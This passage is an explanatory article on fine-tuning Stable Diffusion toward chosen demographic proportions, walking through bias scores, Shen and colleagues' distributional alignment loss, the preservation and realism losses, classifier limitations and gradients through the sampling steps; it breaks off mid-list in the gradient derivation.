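# Fine-tuning text-to-image diffusion models toward target demographic proportions

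## How a diffusion model produces skewed group proportions

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, race or age, but every face in the output has an apparent gender, race and age, and over many images some groups appear far more often than others. Fine-tuning toward target demographic proportions means training a finished model further so that the groups appear in shares the developer has chosen, such as half women and half men. Researchers did much of the founding work in 2023 and 2024 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available model. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) framed the task as distributional alignment, in which training should move the distribution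 of groups for a prompt to a chosen target.

CompVis, which made Stable Diffusion, acknowledged the skew in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. It attributed the skew to training images with mainly English captions and said the model often treats white and western cultures as the default. Following one prompt through the system is the easiest way to see how this happens.

### From the prompt to the image

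The prompt "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person" follows a template that Shen and colleagues filled with 1,000 occupations for training and 50 for testing.

The text encoder is a network that outputs one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar vectors. According to CompVis, the developers took this encoder already trained and kept it fixed while they trained the image generator. The vector for "doctor" therefore carries associations that CLIP learned from its own training data.

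Image generation takes place in a compressed space. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed training one network to compress images into small arrays, called latents, and another to decode latents back into pixels. The diffusion process, which requires a lot of computation, can then run on the latents. Stable Diffusion 1 divides height and width by 8 and uses four channels, so a 512 by 512 pixel colour image, which has 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent with 16,384. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* lists the same text encoder and compression factor for version 1.5.

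The U-Net, the largest network in the system, predicts noise. During its training the developers took the latent of a real image, added a random amount of Gaussian noise, and had the U-Net predict the added noise from the noisy latent and the caption. The loss was the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction, computed for each image separately. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from a latent of pure noise, $z_T$, and applies the following update again and again until it reaches $z_0$:

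$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(g_\phi(P), z_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t w_t$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, where $t$ counts down from $T$ (typically 1,000) to 0.
- $P$ is the prompt, and $g_\phi$ is the text encoder with weights $\phi$.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net with weights $\theta$; its output is the predicted noise.
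- $\beta_t$ is a preset number, the variance of the noise that belongs to step $t$. From it follow $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ and $\bar{\alpha}_t$, the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$.
- $w_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ is a preset number that scales it.

Each update subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little new noise. A thousand U-Net evaluations per image would be slow, so practitioners use faster samplers that rely on the same noise prediction. Shen and colleagues used DPM-Solver++, which needs about 20 steps.

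The prompt influences these steps through the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. At each position in the latent, such a layer computes a query vector $q$ from the image features there. From every token vector $c$ it computes a key $W_K c$ and a value $W_V c$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the values:

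$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. If the position where a face is forming matches strongly with "doctor", the features stored in the value for "doctor" flow into that position at every sampling step. These can include features the prompt never mentioned. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes them as implicit assumptions about an under-specified prompt, and gives as examples the colour of roses, usually red, and the gender of a doctor, usually male.

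Sampling also uses classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The sampler then adds $s$ times the difference between the two predictions to the empty-prompt prediction. CompVis' example code uses $s = 7.5$. A larger $s$ produces images that fit the prompt better and resemble one another more.

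After the last step the decoder turns $z_0$ into the finished image, $x_0$, in a single pass.

### Why a neutral prompt yields a distribution over groups

For a given prompt and given weights, all the variation between images comes from the random noise. One draw of $z_T$ produces an image of a man, and another produces an image of a woman. The probability of "woman" for the doctor prompt is the fraction of noise draws whose images a viewer, or in practice a classifier, would label as showing a woman. Nobody sets this probability directly, since it results from the weights.

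The group proportions a model produces depend first on its training images. The denoising loss rewards predictions that are right on average across images with similar captions, so a model that minimises it approximates the distribution of images given the text. If most training pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a model that matches this data will mostly produce men for that prompt. It is harder to establish whether Stable Diffusion amplifies the skew in its data. Shen and colleagues cite work by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar that found amplified links between gender and occupation, but Gandikota and colleagues caution that amplification can be subtle to quantify. *LightFair* (2025) reports that the text encoder carries bias and that the noise-prediction network enlarges it.

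Guidance may also contribute. In a toy example with three clusters of points, Ho and Salimans showed that stronger guidance concentrates most of the probability in smaller regions. The same effect might well make a minority group rarer among images of doctors, but their image experiments used ImageNet object classes and did not count people.

A developer who wants equal shares might try to add a loss that scores each generated image. No such loss can express a proportion. Let $p$ be the share of women among the model's images for the prompt, let $\ell_W$ be the average loss of the images that show women, and let $\ell_M$ be the average loss of those that show men. The expected loss is then

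$$p\,\ell_W + (1-p)\,\ell_M.$$

This expected loss is linear in $p$, so it is lowest when every image shows the gender with the lower loss. If the two losses are equal, $p$ makes no difference. One half is therefore never the only minimum. Penalising each image unless the classifier returns a probability of 0.5 for "woman" does not help either, because a model could avoid the penalty by producing only faces of ambiguous gender.

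The denoising loss treats images one at a time, but it still teaches the model group proportions because it compares the model with real images from a dataset that has those proportions. A developer who trains on generated images has no such dataset to supply the target proportions and must look at several images together. Shen and colleagues' distributional alignment loss therefore works on a batch and assigns each image in it a target group.

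### The target distribution and the bias score

The target distribution is the set of group proportions the developer wants in the images for a prompt. Developers usually choose equal shares, but Shen and colleagues also trained toward 75 percent young and 25 percent old people, reasoning that views of fairness vary with the issue and the context.

To measure the distance from equal shares they defined a bias score for each prompt $P$:

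$$\text{bias}(P) = \frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i<j}\left|\text{freq}(i)-\text{freq}(j)\right|$$

$K$ is the number of groups, and $\text{freq}(i)$ is the fraction of generated images that a classifier places in group $i$ based on the largest face in each image. The score is the average absolute difference in frequency over all pairs of groups, so 0 means equal shares.

Suppose 60 images for the doctor prompt show 50 men and 10 women. There is one pair of groups, so the score is $|50/60 - 10/60| = 0.67$. An output of 50 women and 10 men would score the same, because the absolute value ignores the direction of the skew.

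Shen and colleagues generated 60 images per prompt to measure bias across two gender groups, 80 for four racial groups, and 160 for the eight combinations of gender and race. The racial groups were Asian, Black, Indian, and a merged group of White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic. The bias scores for these three attributes are on different scales. If all the images show the same group, the score is $2/K$, which is 1 for gender, 0.5 for race and 0.25 for the combinations. A racial bias of 0.42 is therefore more extreme than a gender bias of 0.42.

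Even a model that produces men and women with equal probability would score about 0.10 on average with 60 images, because random samples seldom split 30 to 30. Differences of a few hundredths on a single prompt therefore carry little information.

### How skewed the original model was

Over the 50 test occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average gender bias of 0.67, which is equivalent to one gender appearing in about five of every six images. The bias varied widely across prompts (±0.29). The count of 50 men and 10 women above is an invented example with the same score as the measured average, because the test list includes "cardiologist" and "general internal medicine physician" but not plain "doctor".

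In a further experiment Shen and colleagues measured the unmodified model on other kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Number tested | Gender bias | Racial bias | Bias over gender-race combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 50 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Sports | 50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Occupations with a style or context | 19 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Personal descriptors | 10 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
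| Score if all images show one group | – | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Race was more skewed than gender throughout. For occupations, a racial bias of 0.42 means that about 88 percent of images show one group, if the other three split the rest equally. One test prompt, for an "electrical and electronics repairer", produced mostly images of white men, with a gender bias of 0.84 and a racial bias of 0.48.

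The score has to be computed separately for each prompt because pooling all the images can hide skew. A model that generated only male mechanics and only female secretaries, for example, could look balanced overall. The original model had this problem with age. Old people made up 20 percent of its images on average, not far from the 25 percent that Shen and colleagues later set as a target, but the spread across occupations was 26 percentage points, and the images for "senator" showed only old people.

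All these figures depend on classifiers that sort faces into a few fixed categories. A score of 0 means the classifier's labels occur equally often. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their categories leave out people with non-binary gender identities and mixed racial backgrounds, and that relying on faces may neglect other characteristics.

### Measuring how much else has changed

Equal proportions would be of little use if the images no longer showed doctors or if every background had also changed. Three automatic scores check for these problems. Each converts its two inputs into vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them, so a higher score means greater similarity.

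CLIP-T uses CLIP's image and text encoders to measure how well an image fits its prompt. The original model scored 0.39 on the occupational prompts. CLIP-I compares the fine-tuned model's image with the one the original model makes from the same prompt and initial noise. DINO similarity makes the same comparison with features from DINO, an image network trained without captions.

Fixing the noise means that differences measured by CLIP-I and DINO reflect the fine-tuning. Two images of a doctor generated from different noise would differ in pose, clothing and background even with the same weights. A perfect score on either measure is not the goal, since changing a man into a woman must change the image. Shen and colleagues also caution that CLIP and DINO can have their own biases.

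### Where the weights can change

The sampling equation contains two sets of weights, $\phi$ in the text encoder and $\theta$ in the U-Net. The text encoder has about 123 million of them and the U-Net about 860 million. Retraining either in full is costly, and developers often train a LoRA adapter in its place, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models. The original weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, stays frozen. Beside it the developer adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so that an input $x$ now produces

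$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. Shen and colleagues used rank 50, which requires training 76,800 parameters for a 768 by 768 matrix instead of all 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before when training begins. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ so that the model runs at its original speed.

Soft tokens, which are smaller still, are trainable vectors placed before the prompt's word vectors. They have the same format as word vectors but need not correspond to any word. Training adjusts their values and leaves all the networks' weights unchanged. Shen and colleagues trained five soft tokens.

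Developers can therefore intervene at several points along the path from prompt to image:

- the vectors that enter the text encoder, by adding soft tokens;
- the text encoder itself, in full or through LoRA adapters;
- the cross-attention layers, above all the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ that convert the prompt's vectors into keys and values;
- the U-Net more broadly, including the layers that process only image features;
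- the text encoder and the U-Net together.

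## The loss that gives each image in a batch a target group

Training any of these weights requires a loss that falls as the groups in the images approach their target proportions. The distributional alignment loss (DAL) of Shen and colleagues assigns each image in a batch a target group, chosen so that the batch as a whole would follow the target distribution, and penalises images that don't match their assigned groups.

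All the images in a batch come from the same prompt. If a batch mixed prompts for different occupations, opposite skews could cancel out, as they can in a pooled bias score.

The bias score can't serve as the loss because it is based on label counts. A slight change to a face usually leaves every count unchanged, so the score doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. The DAL instead uses the classifier's probabilities, which change smoothly with the pixels.

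### Classifying the faces

In each training step the model generates $N$ images, $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(N)}$, from one prompt and different noise. Shen and colleagues used $N = 24$ when they adjusted gender alone. A face detector $d_{\text{face}}$ crops the face from each image, or the largest face if there are several. A classifier $h$ receives only this crop and returns a probability for each of the $K$ groups:

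$$p^{(i)} = h\big(d_{\text{face}}(x^{(i)})\big) = \big[p^{(i)}_1, \dots, p^{(i)}_K\big]$$

Shen and colleagues trained the classifiers beforehand. They trained the gender classifier on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. CelebA has no race labels, so they trained the race classifier on FairFace (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), a set of 108,501 face photographs, mainly from Flickr, labeled for race, gender and age.

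An image in which the detector finds no face gets no alignment loss. If this were the only loss, fine-tuning could reduce it by teaching the model to generate doctors seen from behind. A separate term discourages this by penalizing differences between each image and the original model's version, even when the detector finds no face.

Suppose a batch of 24 images for one occupation shows 20 men and 4 women. Its gender bias is 0.67, the same as Stable Diffusion 1.5's average on the test occupations. The classifier's probability of "woman" is about 0.98 for each woman and 0.02 for each man, with small differences between images.

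### Finding the cheapest assignment

The next step draws $N$ group labels at random from the target distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each label is a one-hot vector $u$, a list of $K$ numbers with a 1 for its group and 0 everywhere else. With a half-and-half target, 24 draws might produce 13 labels for "woman" and 11 for "man".

These labels don't belong to particular images yet. A permutation $\sigma$ of the numbers 1 to $N$ describes one way of handing them out, in which image $i$ receives label $\sigma_i$. The method chooses the permutation with the smallest total distance between the classifier's probabilities and the labels:

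$$\sigma^* = \underset{\sigma}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| p^{(i)} - u^{(\sigma_i)} \right|_2$$

This is the optimal transport assignment. The name comes from Gaspard Monge's 1781 problem of moving earth from one set of places to another with the least effort. Here the effort is how much the classifier's output for each image would have to change to match the image's label.

With two groups the problem has a simple solution. Let $f_i$ be the probability of "woman" for image $i$, so that $p^{(i)} = [1-f_i,\ f_i]$. The distance from this point to the label "woman" is $\sqrt{2}(1-f_i)$, and the distance to "man" is $\sqrt{2}f_i$. If $m$ of the labels say "woman" and $S$ is the set of images that receive them, the total cost is

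$$\sqrt{2}\left(m + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - 2\sum_{i \in S} f_i\right).$$

Only the last sum depends on which images are in $S$, and the cost is lowest when $S$ holds the $m$ images with the highest $f_i$. The method can therefore rank the images by their probability of "woman" and give the "woman" labels to the top $m$. In the example batch, the 13 "woman" labels go to the 4 women and to the 9 men with the highest probability of "woman". The other 11 men receive the target "man".

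Handing out the labels at random would work much worse. On average half of the images, 12 of the 24, would receive the opposite gender as their target, including some of the few women. Over many training steps the same initial noise would also receive both labels about equally often. The average penalty for that noise would then be

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln f - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-f),$$

which is lowest at $f = 0.5$. Training would push every face toward ambiguous gender, the same failure that results from asking each image separately for a probability of one half. The ranking avoids this because an image that is already close to a group tends to receive that group again.

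With more than two groups, a single ranking is no longer enough, because an image may be the second-best candidate for several groups at once. Its assignment also depends on those of all the other images. Standard algorithms solve this problem exactly without trying every permutation (about $6 \times 10^{23}$ for 24 images).

### Averaging over draws

A single random draw of labels is noisy. One draw might contain 9 labels for "woman" and the next 15, so an image in the middle of the ranking would keep switching targets. The method therefore averages the assignment over all the draws that the target distribution could produce:

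$$q^{(i)} = \mathbb{E}_{u^{(1)},\dots,u^{(N)} \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[u^{(\sigma^*_i)}\right]$$

The $k$-th entry of the vector $q^{(i)}$ is the probability that image $i$ would have group $k$ as its target if the batch followed the target distribution. The vector can be computed exactly for a small number of groups. For larger numbers, Shen and colleagues approximate it by drawing many sets of labels and averaging the results.

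In the two-group case the exact answer follows from the ranking. The image of rank $r$, counting from the highest probability of "woman", receives that label whenever a draw contains at least $r$ of them. With equal shares the number of "woman" labels follows a binomial distribution, so

$$q^{(i)}_{\text{woman}} = P\big(\text{Binomial}(N, 0.5) \ge r\big).$$

For a batch of four images, the probabilities of being assigned the target "woman" are 0.94, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.06. The first image will very likely get the target "woman" and the last "man", while the middle two could get either target.

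These values depend only on rank, so a batch of four images has the same four values whether it shows four men, four women, or two of each.

### Dropping uncertain targets and computing the loss

From each $q^{(i)}$ the method takes the most likely group as the target $y^{(i)}$ and the probability of that group as the confidence $c^{(i)}$:

$$y^{(i)} = \arg\max_k\, q^{(i)}_k, \qquad c^{(i)} = \max_k\, q^{(i)}_k$$

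Images whose confidence is below a threshold $C$ drop out. The rest incur a cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the target group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[c^{(i)} \ge C\big]\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(h(x^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The update treats the targets as fixed labels, so the loss can fall only if the images change. Its gradient passes back through the classifier, the image decoder and the sampling steps to the weights being fine-tuned.

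Shen and colleagues set the confidence threshold for gender at $C = 0.8$. In a batch of four, only the first and last images would meet it. In their batch of 24, images ranked 1 to 10 receive the target "woman" and those ranked 15 to 24 receive the target "man". The four images in between have confidences of 0.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.73, so they are excluded.

In the example batch, the 4 women and the 6 men ranked just below them therefore have the target "woman". Each of these 6 men has a loss of $-\ln 0.02 = 3.9$. The 14 images that already match their targets have a loss of $-\ln 0.98 = 0.02$ each, and the last four have a loss of 0. The batch loss is the sum of these divided by 24, about 0.99, and nearly all of it comes from the 6 images that would have to change.

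Without a threshold, images in the middle of the ranking would receive full-strength targets despite weak evidence for either group. Using the soft values $q^{(i)}$ directly as targets would again encourage ambiguous images. For the image of rank 12, with a value of 0.58, the cross-entropy would be lowest when the classifier returned 0.58 for "woman".

The threshold also makes the loss tolerate some imbalance within a batch. If the classifier is sure of every face, a batch with 10 to 14 women contains no image whose gender conflicts with its target. A model that averaged 10 women in 24, or 42 percent, still wouldn't stay there, because its batches would vary. By the binomial distribution, about 42 percent of them would have fewer than 10 women and about 3 percent would have more than 14. The loss would make far more corrections toward women than toward men, so the share of women would keep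 rising.

### Unequal targets

The same procedure works for any target distribution, because it uses the target only to draw the random labels. If the developer wants 75 percent young and 25 percent old people, the number of "old" labels in a batch follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.25. Ranking the images by their probability of "old" then gives the following targets, shown beside those for equal shares. The threshold is 0.8 throughout, and group A is the group used for the ranking, such as "woman" or "old".

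| Batch size | Target share of group A | Ranks with target A | Ranks ignored | Ranks with target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 2–3 | 4 |
| 24 | 50% | 1–10 | 11–14 | 15–24 |
| 4 | 25% | none | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| 24 | 25% | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–24 |

With 24 images, four receive the target "old", sixteen receive the target "young", and four are ignored. Only 20 percent of the assigned targets are "old", but the ignored images correct for this. A model that already produced 25 percent old people would have between four and eight in about 76 percent of its batches, and would fall below or rise above that range about equally often.

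The batch of four is too small for this target. Even the oldest-looking face gets the label "old" in only 68 percent of draws, so it never passes the threshold, while the two youngest-looking faces always pass it. The loss would then push only toward young faces. A group with a small target share needs a larger batch or a lower threshold.

Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment that adjusted age along with gender and race. A model could meet an overall target of 25 percent old people by showing, for example, young white women and old Black men. They therefore strengthened the loss to target 75 percent young and 25 percent old people within each combination of gender and race. They used batches of 40 and lowered the threshold to 0.7.

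With eight combinations of gender and race, a batch of 40 averages five images of each. The oldest-looking of five images receives the label "old" in 76 percent of draws. That is above a threshold of 0.7 but below one of 0.8, so if each combination had exactly five images, a threshold of 0.8 would remove every "old" target.

For equal shares over the eight combinations, they used batches of 32 and a threshold of 0.6. A draw contains at least three labels for a given combination with probability 0.78, so a threshold of 0.8 would often have left only two images per combination with a confident target.

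### Why the split isn't fixed

Shen and colleagues rejected the simpler option of always using 12 labels for "woman" and 12 for "man" instead of random draws, because a fixed split is stricter than the target distribution requires for a finite batch and doesn't account for how sensitive the assignment is to small differences between images.

The first problem appears even in a model that has reached its target. If each image independently has a one-half chance of showing a woman, only 16 percent of batches of 24 will contain exactly 12 women. In the other 84 percent, a fixed split would assign at least one image a target of the other gender. With random labels and a threshold of 0.8, about 69 percent of all batches contain no wrong target.

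The sensitivity is greatest in a skewed batch. Suppose all 24 images show men and the probabilities of "woman" range from 0.01 to 0.03. The probabilities for the images ranked 12th and 13th may differ by less than 0.001, so a tiny change in the weights can swap their ranks. A fixed split would give these images opposite targets at full strength, and the targets could switch at the next step. Averaging gives each target a confidence of only 0.58, so the threshold removes both.

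This loss pushes the model toward the target proportions somewhat less strongly than a fixed split would. In the example batch with 4 women, a fixed split would assign the target "woman" to 8 images of men instead of 6. A fixed split would therefore correct the proportions faster early in training, when nearly every batch is skewed, but its disadvantages grow as the model approaches balance.

### Keeping the rest of the image in place

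The alignment loss doesn't reward the model for still showing a doctor. It would be just as low if every image with the target "woman" showed the same woman against the same blank wall. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues added an image-preservation loss and a face-realism loss to the alignment loss, each multiplied by its own weight.

The image-preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}$ uses a frozen copy of the original model. For each image $x^{(i)}$ the frozen copy generates a counterpart $o^{(i)}$ from the same prompt and initial noise. The loss measures how far apart the two are in the features of CLIP and DINO:

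$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-\cos\big(\text{CLIP}(x^{(i)}), \text{CLIP}(o^{(i)})\big) + 1-\cos\big(\text{DINO}(x^{(i)}), \text{DINO}(o^{(i)})\big)\Big]$$

It is zero if the features match exactly. Shen and colleagues used both CLIP and DINO because only CLIP learned from captions. Comparing the features this way is almost the same measurement as CLIP-I and DINO similarity, which they used to judge the finished model. Training directly on a score tends to inflate it, so they evaluated with different, larger versions of both networks.

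Comparing each image with the original from the same noise draw discourages the collapse into one repeated picture, since 24 noise draws give 24 different originals. It also helps preserve each image's clothing, setting and framing. But the comparison also covers the person, which works against alignment. If the original shows a man and the target is "woman", any successful change moves the image's features away from those of the original.

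An invented example shows how strong the conflict can be. Suppose that turning a man into a woman lowers the CLIP similarity to 0.7 and the DINO similarity to 0.6, which adds 0.7 to the bracket in the formula. With a weight of 8, the penalty is 5.6. The change lowers the cross-entropy by only about 3.9, so training would favour leaving the man unchanged. With a weight of 1.6, the penalty is 1.1, which is less than the drop in cross-entropy, so training would favour the change.

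Shen and colleagues therefore make the weight depend on whether the image needs to change. They compare the target group $y^{(i)}$ with the group that the classifier assigns to the original image. If the two match, the full weight applies and the image should stay almost unchanged. If they differ, a smaller weight applies outside the face and the smallest weight applies on the face. In the gender experiment, the three weights were 8, 1.6 and 0.32.

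This concentrates the change in the face crop that the classifier uses, but the weight outside the face can't be too high either. Hair and clothing fall partly outside the crop, and preserving them too strictly could leave a woman's face on an otherwise unchanged picture of a man.

The face-realism loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}}$ compares each generated face with a set $\mathcal{D}_F$ of photographs of real people:

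$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-\max_{F \in \mathcal{D}_F}\cos\big(\text{emb}(d_{\text{face}}(x^{(i)})),\, \text{emb}(F)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\text{emb}$ is a face-recognition network that turns a face into a vector. Shen and colleagues' published formula has a minimum in place of the maximum. A minimum would select the least similar photograph, but they refer to the closest face, which requires the maximum.

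This term is necessary because a classifier can assign a high probability to "woman" for a face that no person would find convincing. Any pixel change that raises this probability lowers the alignment loss, including changes to skin texture that mean nothing to a viewer. Requiring the generated face to be close to some real face rules out some of these changes, but not all, as the U-Net experiments later showed.

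The term can also slow the alignment. While a face is changing from male to female, its closest match in the photographs may still be a man, and the loss then pulls it back. Once the face has changed enough, its closest match will be a woman, and the loss will support the change. A realism loss based on CelebA could also favour white faces, even in a run that targets only gender. Kärkkäinen and Joo found that most earlier face datasets, above all those of celebrities and politicians, consisted largely of white faces.

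The settings varied considerably between the four main experiments:

| Setting | Gender | Race | Gender and race | Gender, race and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size $N$ | 24 | 32 | 32 | 40 |
| Confidence threshold $C$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Image weight, original already fits | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Image weight outside the face, change needed | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 for gender, 4.8 for race | 1.6 for gender, 2.4 for race and age |
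| Image weight on the face, change needed | 0.32 | 1.08 | 0.32 for gender, 1.44 for race | 0.32 for gender, 0.72 for race and age |
| Face-realism weight | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Source of real faces | CelebA | FairFace | FairFace | FairFace |
| Training iterations | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Hours on eight A100 GPUs | 48 | 48 | 48 | 56 |

Shen and colleagues preserved the surroundings more strictly when race had to change than when gender did. They saved a checkpoint every 200 iterations and reported the best one. A developer who wants to adjust a new attribute must choose at least six numbers, and each full trial takes two days on eight data-centre GPUs.

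### What the classifier counts as a group

The alignment loss measures gender, race and age only through the classifier, so the classifier's categories and errors become part of the target.

The gender experiment used two groups, "man" and "woman". Shen and colleagues wrote that going beyond these is difficult because it is unclear how an image should represent a non-binary identity and there are no public datasets to train on. The loss is another obstacle, because each image has a single target group and the cross-entropy approaches zero only as the classifier becomes certain of that group. A face with a probability of 0.5 for each group has a loss of 0.69 whichever target it is given. This stops the model from meeting the target proportions with ambiguous faces, but it also favours typical-looking men and women over people the classifier can't confidently assign to either group.

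The race labels come from annotators' judgements. Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each face to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and accepted a label if at least two agreed. If all three disagreed, they showed the face to three more workers and discarded it if those workers also disagreed. They then trained a model on these labels and rechecked the faces on which it differed from the annotators. The labels describe how people perceive a face, which may differ from how the person in the photograph identifies.

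Kärkkäinen and Joo defined seven race categories for FairFace: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started with categories from the United States census and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. Shen and colleagues write of eight categories rather than seven. They merged the seven into the four groups of their bias score because their classifiers had trouble telling some of them apart.

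The same difficulty appears in Kärkkäinen and Joo's own tests of a FairFace-trained classifier on photographs from Twitter, news media and protests. It correctly classified 93 percent of white faces and 82 percent of Black faces, but only 38 percent of Southeast Asian and 25 percent of Latino faces. With the two Asian categories combined, accuracy rose to 88 percent. An alignment loss with seven groups would have given many images target groups that the classifier often misidentifies.

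Merging groups means the loss doesn't measure differences within them. A model could generate only white faces for the White, Middle Eastern and Latino group and still have a racial bias of 0. Merging also changes the target proportions. Equal shares over the four merged groups give each 25 percent, whereas equal shares over the original seven would have given White, Middle Eastern and Latino people 43 percent combined, Asian people 29 percent, and Black and Indian people 14 percent each.

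Errors that fall unevenly on the groups shift the proportions as well. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's tests a gender classifier trained on CelebA was right for 95 percent of women but only 83 percent of men. For East Asian men the figure was 65 percent. Suppose a model satisfied such a classifier exactly, so that half its images had the label "woman". If $w$ is the true share of women, then

$$0.947\,w + 0.171\,(1-w) = 0.5,$$

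which gives $w = 0.42$. The images would show about 42 percent women and 58 percent men, with some of the men counted as women.

The calculation is only a guide, because these error rates come from one 2019 classifier tested on real photographs. Shen and colleagues trained their own classifier on CelebA, and generated portraits of a single face may be easier or harder to label. They measured the results with separately trained classifiers, which helps detect a model that has only learned the quirks of one network. This offers less protection against errors that come from the training photographs, since a second network trained on similar data would probably share them.

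Age is even harder to classify. Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier chose the right age band for 54 percent of all faces and 43 percent of those between 30 and 49. Shen and colleagues had the easier task of separating only two classes, but they placed the border between young and old at 39, in the middle of the 30-to-49 range.

A developer could instead define the groups by what a model has learned about words such as "woman". Shen and colleagues mention this option but doubt that it would be free of stereotypes or serve people with atypical features any better. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that also aims at a target distribution, usually equal shares, but leaves the diffusion model and text encoder frozen. During sampling, it uses CLIP to compare the current estimate of the clean image with a written description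 of the target group, and adjusts the prompt's vectors accordingly. A developer can target any group they can describe in words, but who counts as a member depends on the associations CLIP learned from its training captions.

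## Sending the gradient back through the sampling steps

The alignment loss depends on a finished image, because the face detector and the classifier work on pixels. Lowering the loss requires calculating how a change in the weights would alter an image that took about 20 sampling steps to produce. Direct fine-tuning (DFT) does this by sending the gradient of the loss back through those steps. The exact gradient can become so large and erratic that training stalls, so Shen and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one.

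### How this differs from ordinary diffusion training

The denoising loss used to train Stable Diffusion can be computed without generating a finished image. For each training image, the U-Net predicts the noise at one step chosen at random from 1,000, so it runs once and the gradient passes back through it once.

The alignment loss can't be computed directly on noisy images, because a classifier trained on clean photographs is unreliable on them. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) discuss two ways around this in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. A developer could train a new classifier on noisy images, which rules out using existing ones, or estimate the clean image from a noisy latent in a single step, which gives a blurry result when much noise remains. Clark and colleagues avoided both problems by scoring only the final image, as did Shen and colleagues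 around the same time.

DFT therefore runs the whole sampler from $z_T$ to $z_0$, decodes the image $x_0$ and computes the loss $\mathcal{L}(x_0)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the U-Net's weights $\theta$ has three factors:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dx_0}\,\frac{dx_0}{dz_0}\,\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}$$

The first describes how the loss changes with the pixels, and the second how the pixels change with the final latent. Both are routine to compute. The third, how the final latent changes with the weights, is difficult because the same weights act at every step and each step's output is the next step's input. Clark and colleagues compare the problem to training a recurrent neural network, which applies the same weights repeatedly to process a sequence.

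### The exact gradient

Shen and colleagues wrote the third factor as a sum over the sampling steps. They derived this sum for the U-Net's weights, but the same difficulty arises when training the text encoder or soft tokens instead.

$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,B_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial \theta}$$

$$A_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}, \qquad B_1 = I, \qquad B_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(I - \frac{\beta_s}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_s}}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon^{(s)}}{\partial z_s}\right)$$

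Here $\epsilon^{(t)}$ is the noise that the U-Net predicts at step $t$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each term in the sum has three parts:

- The local gradient $\partial \epsilon^{(t)}/\partial \theta$ describes how the prediction at step $t$ would change if the weights changed and the latent entering that step stayed the same.
- $A_t$ is a number fixed by the noise schedule. It gives the direct weight of that prediction in the final latent.
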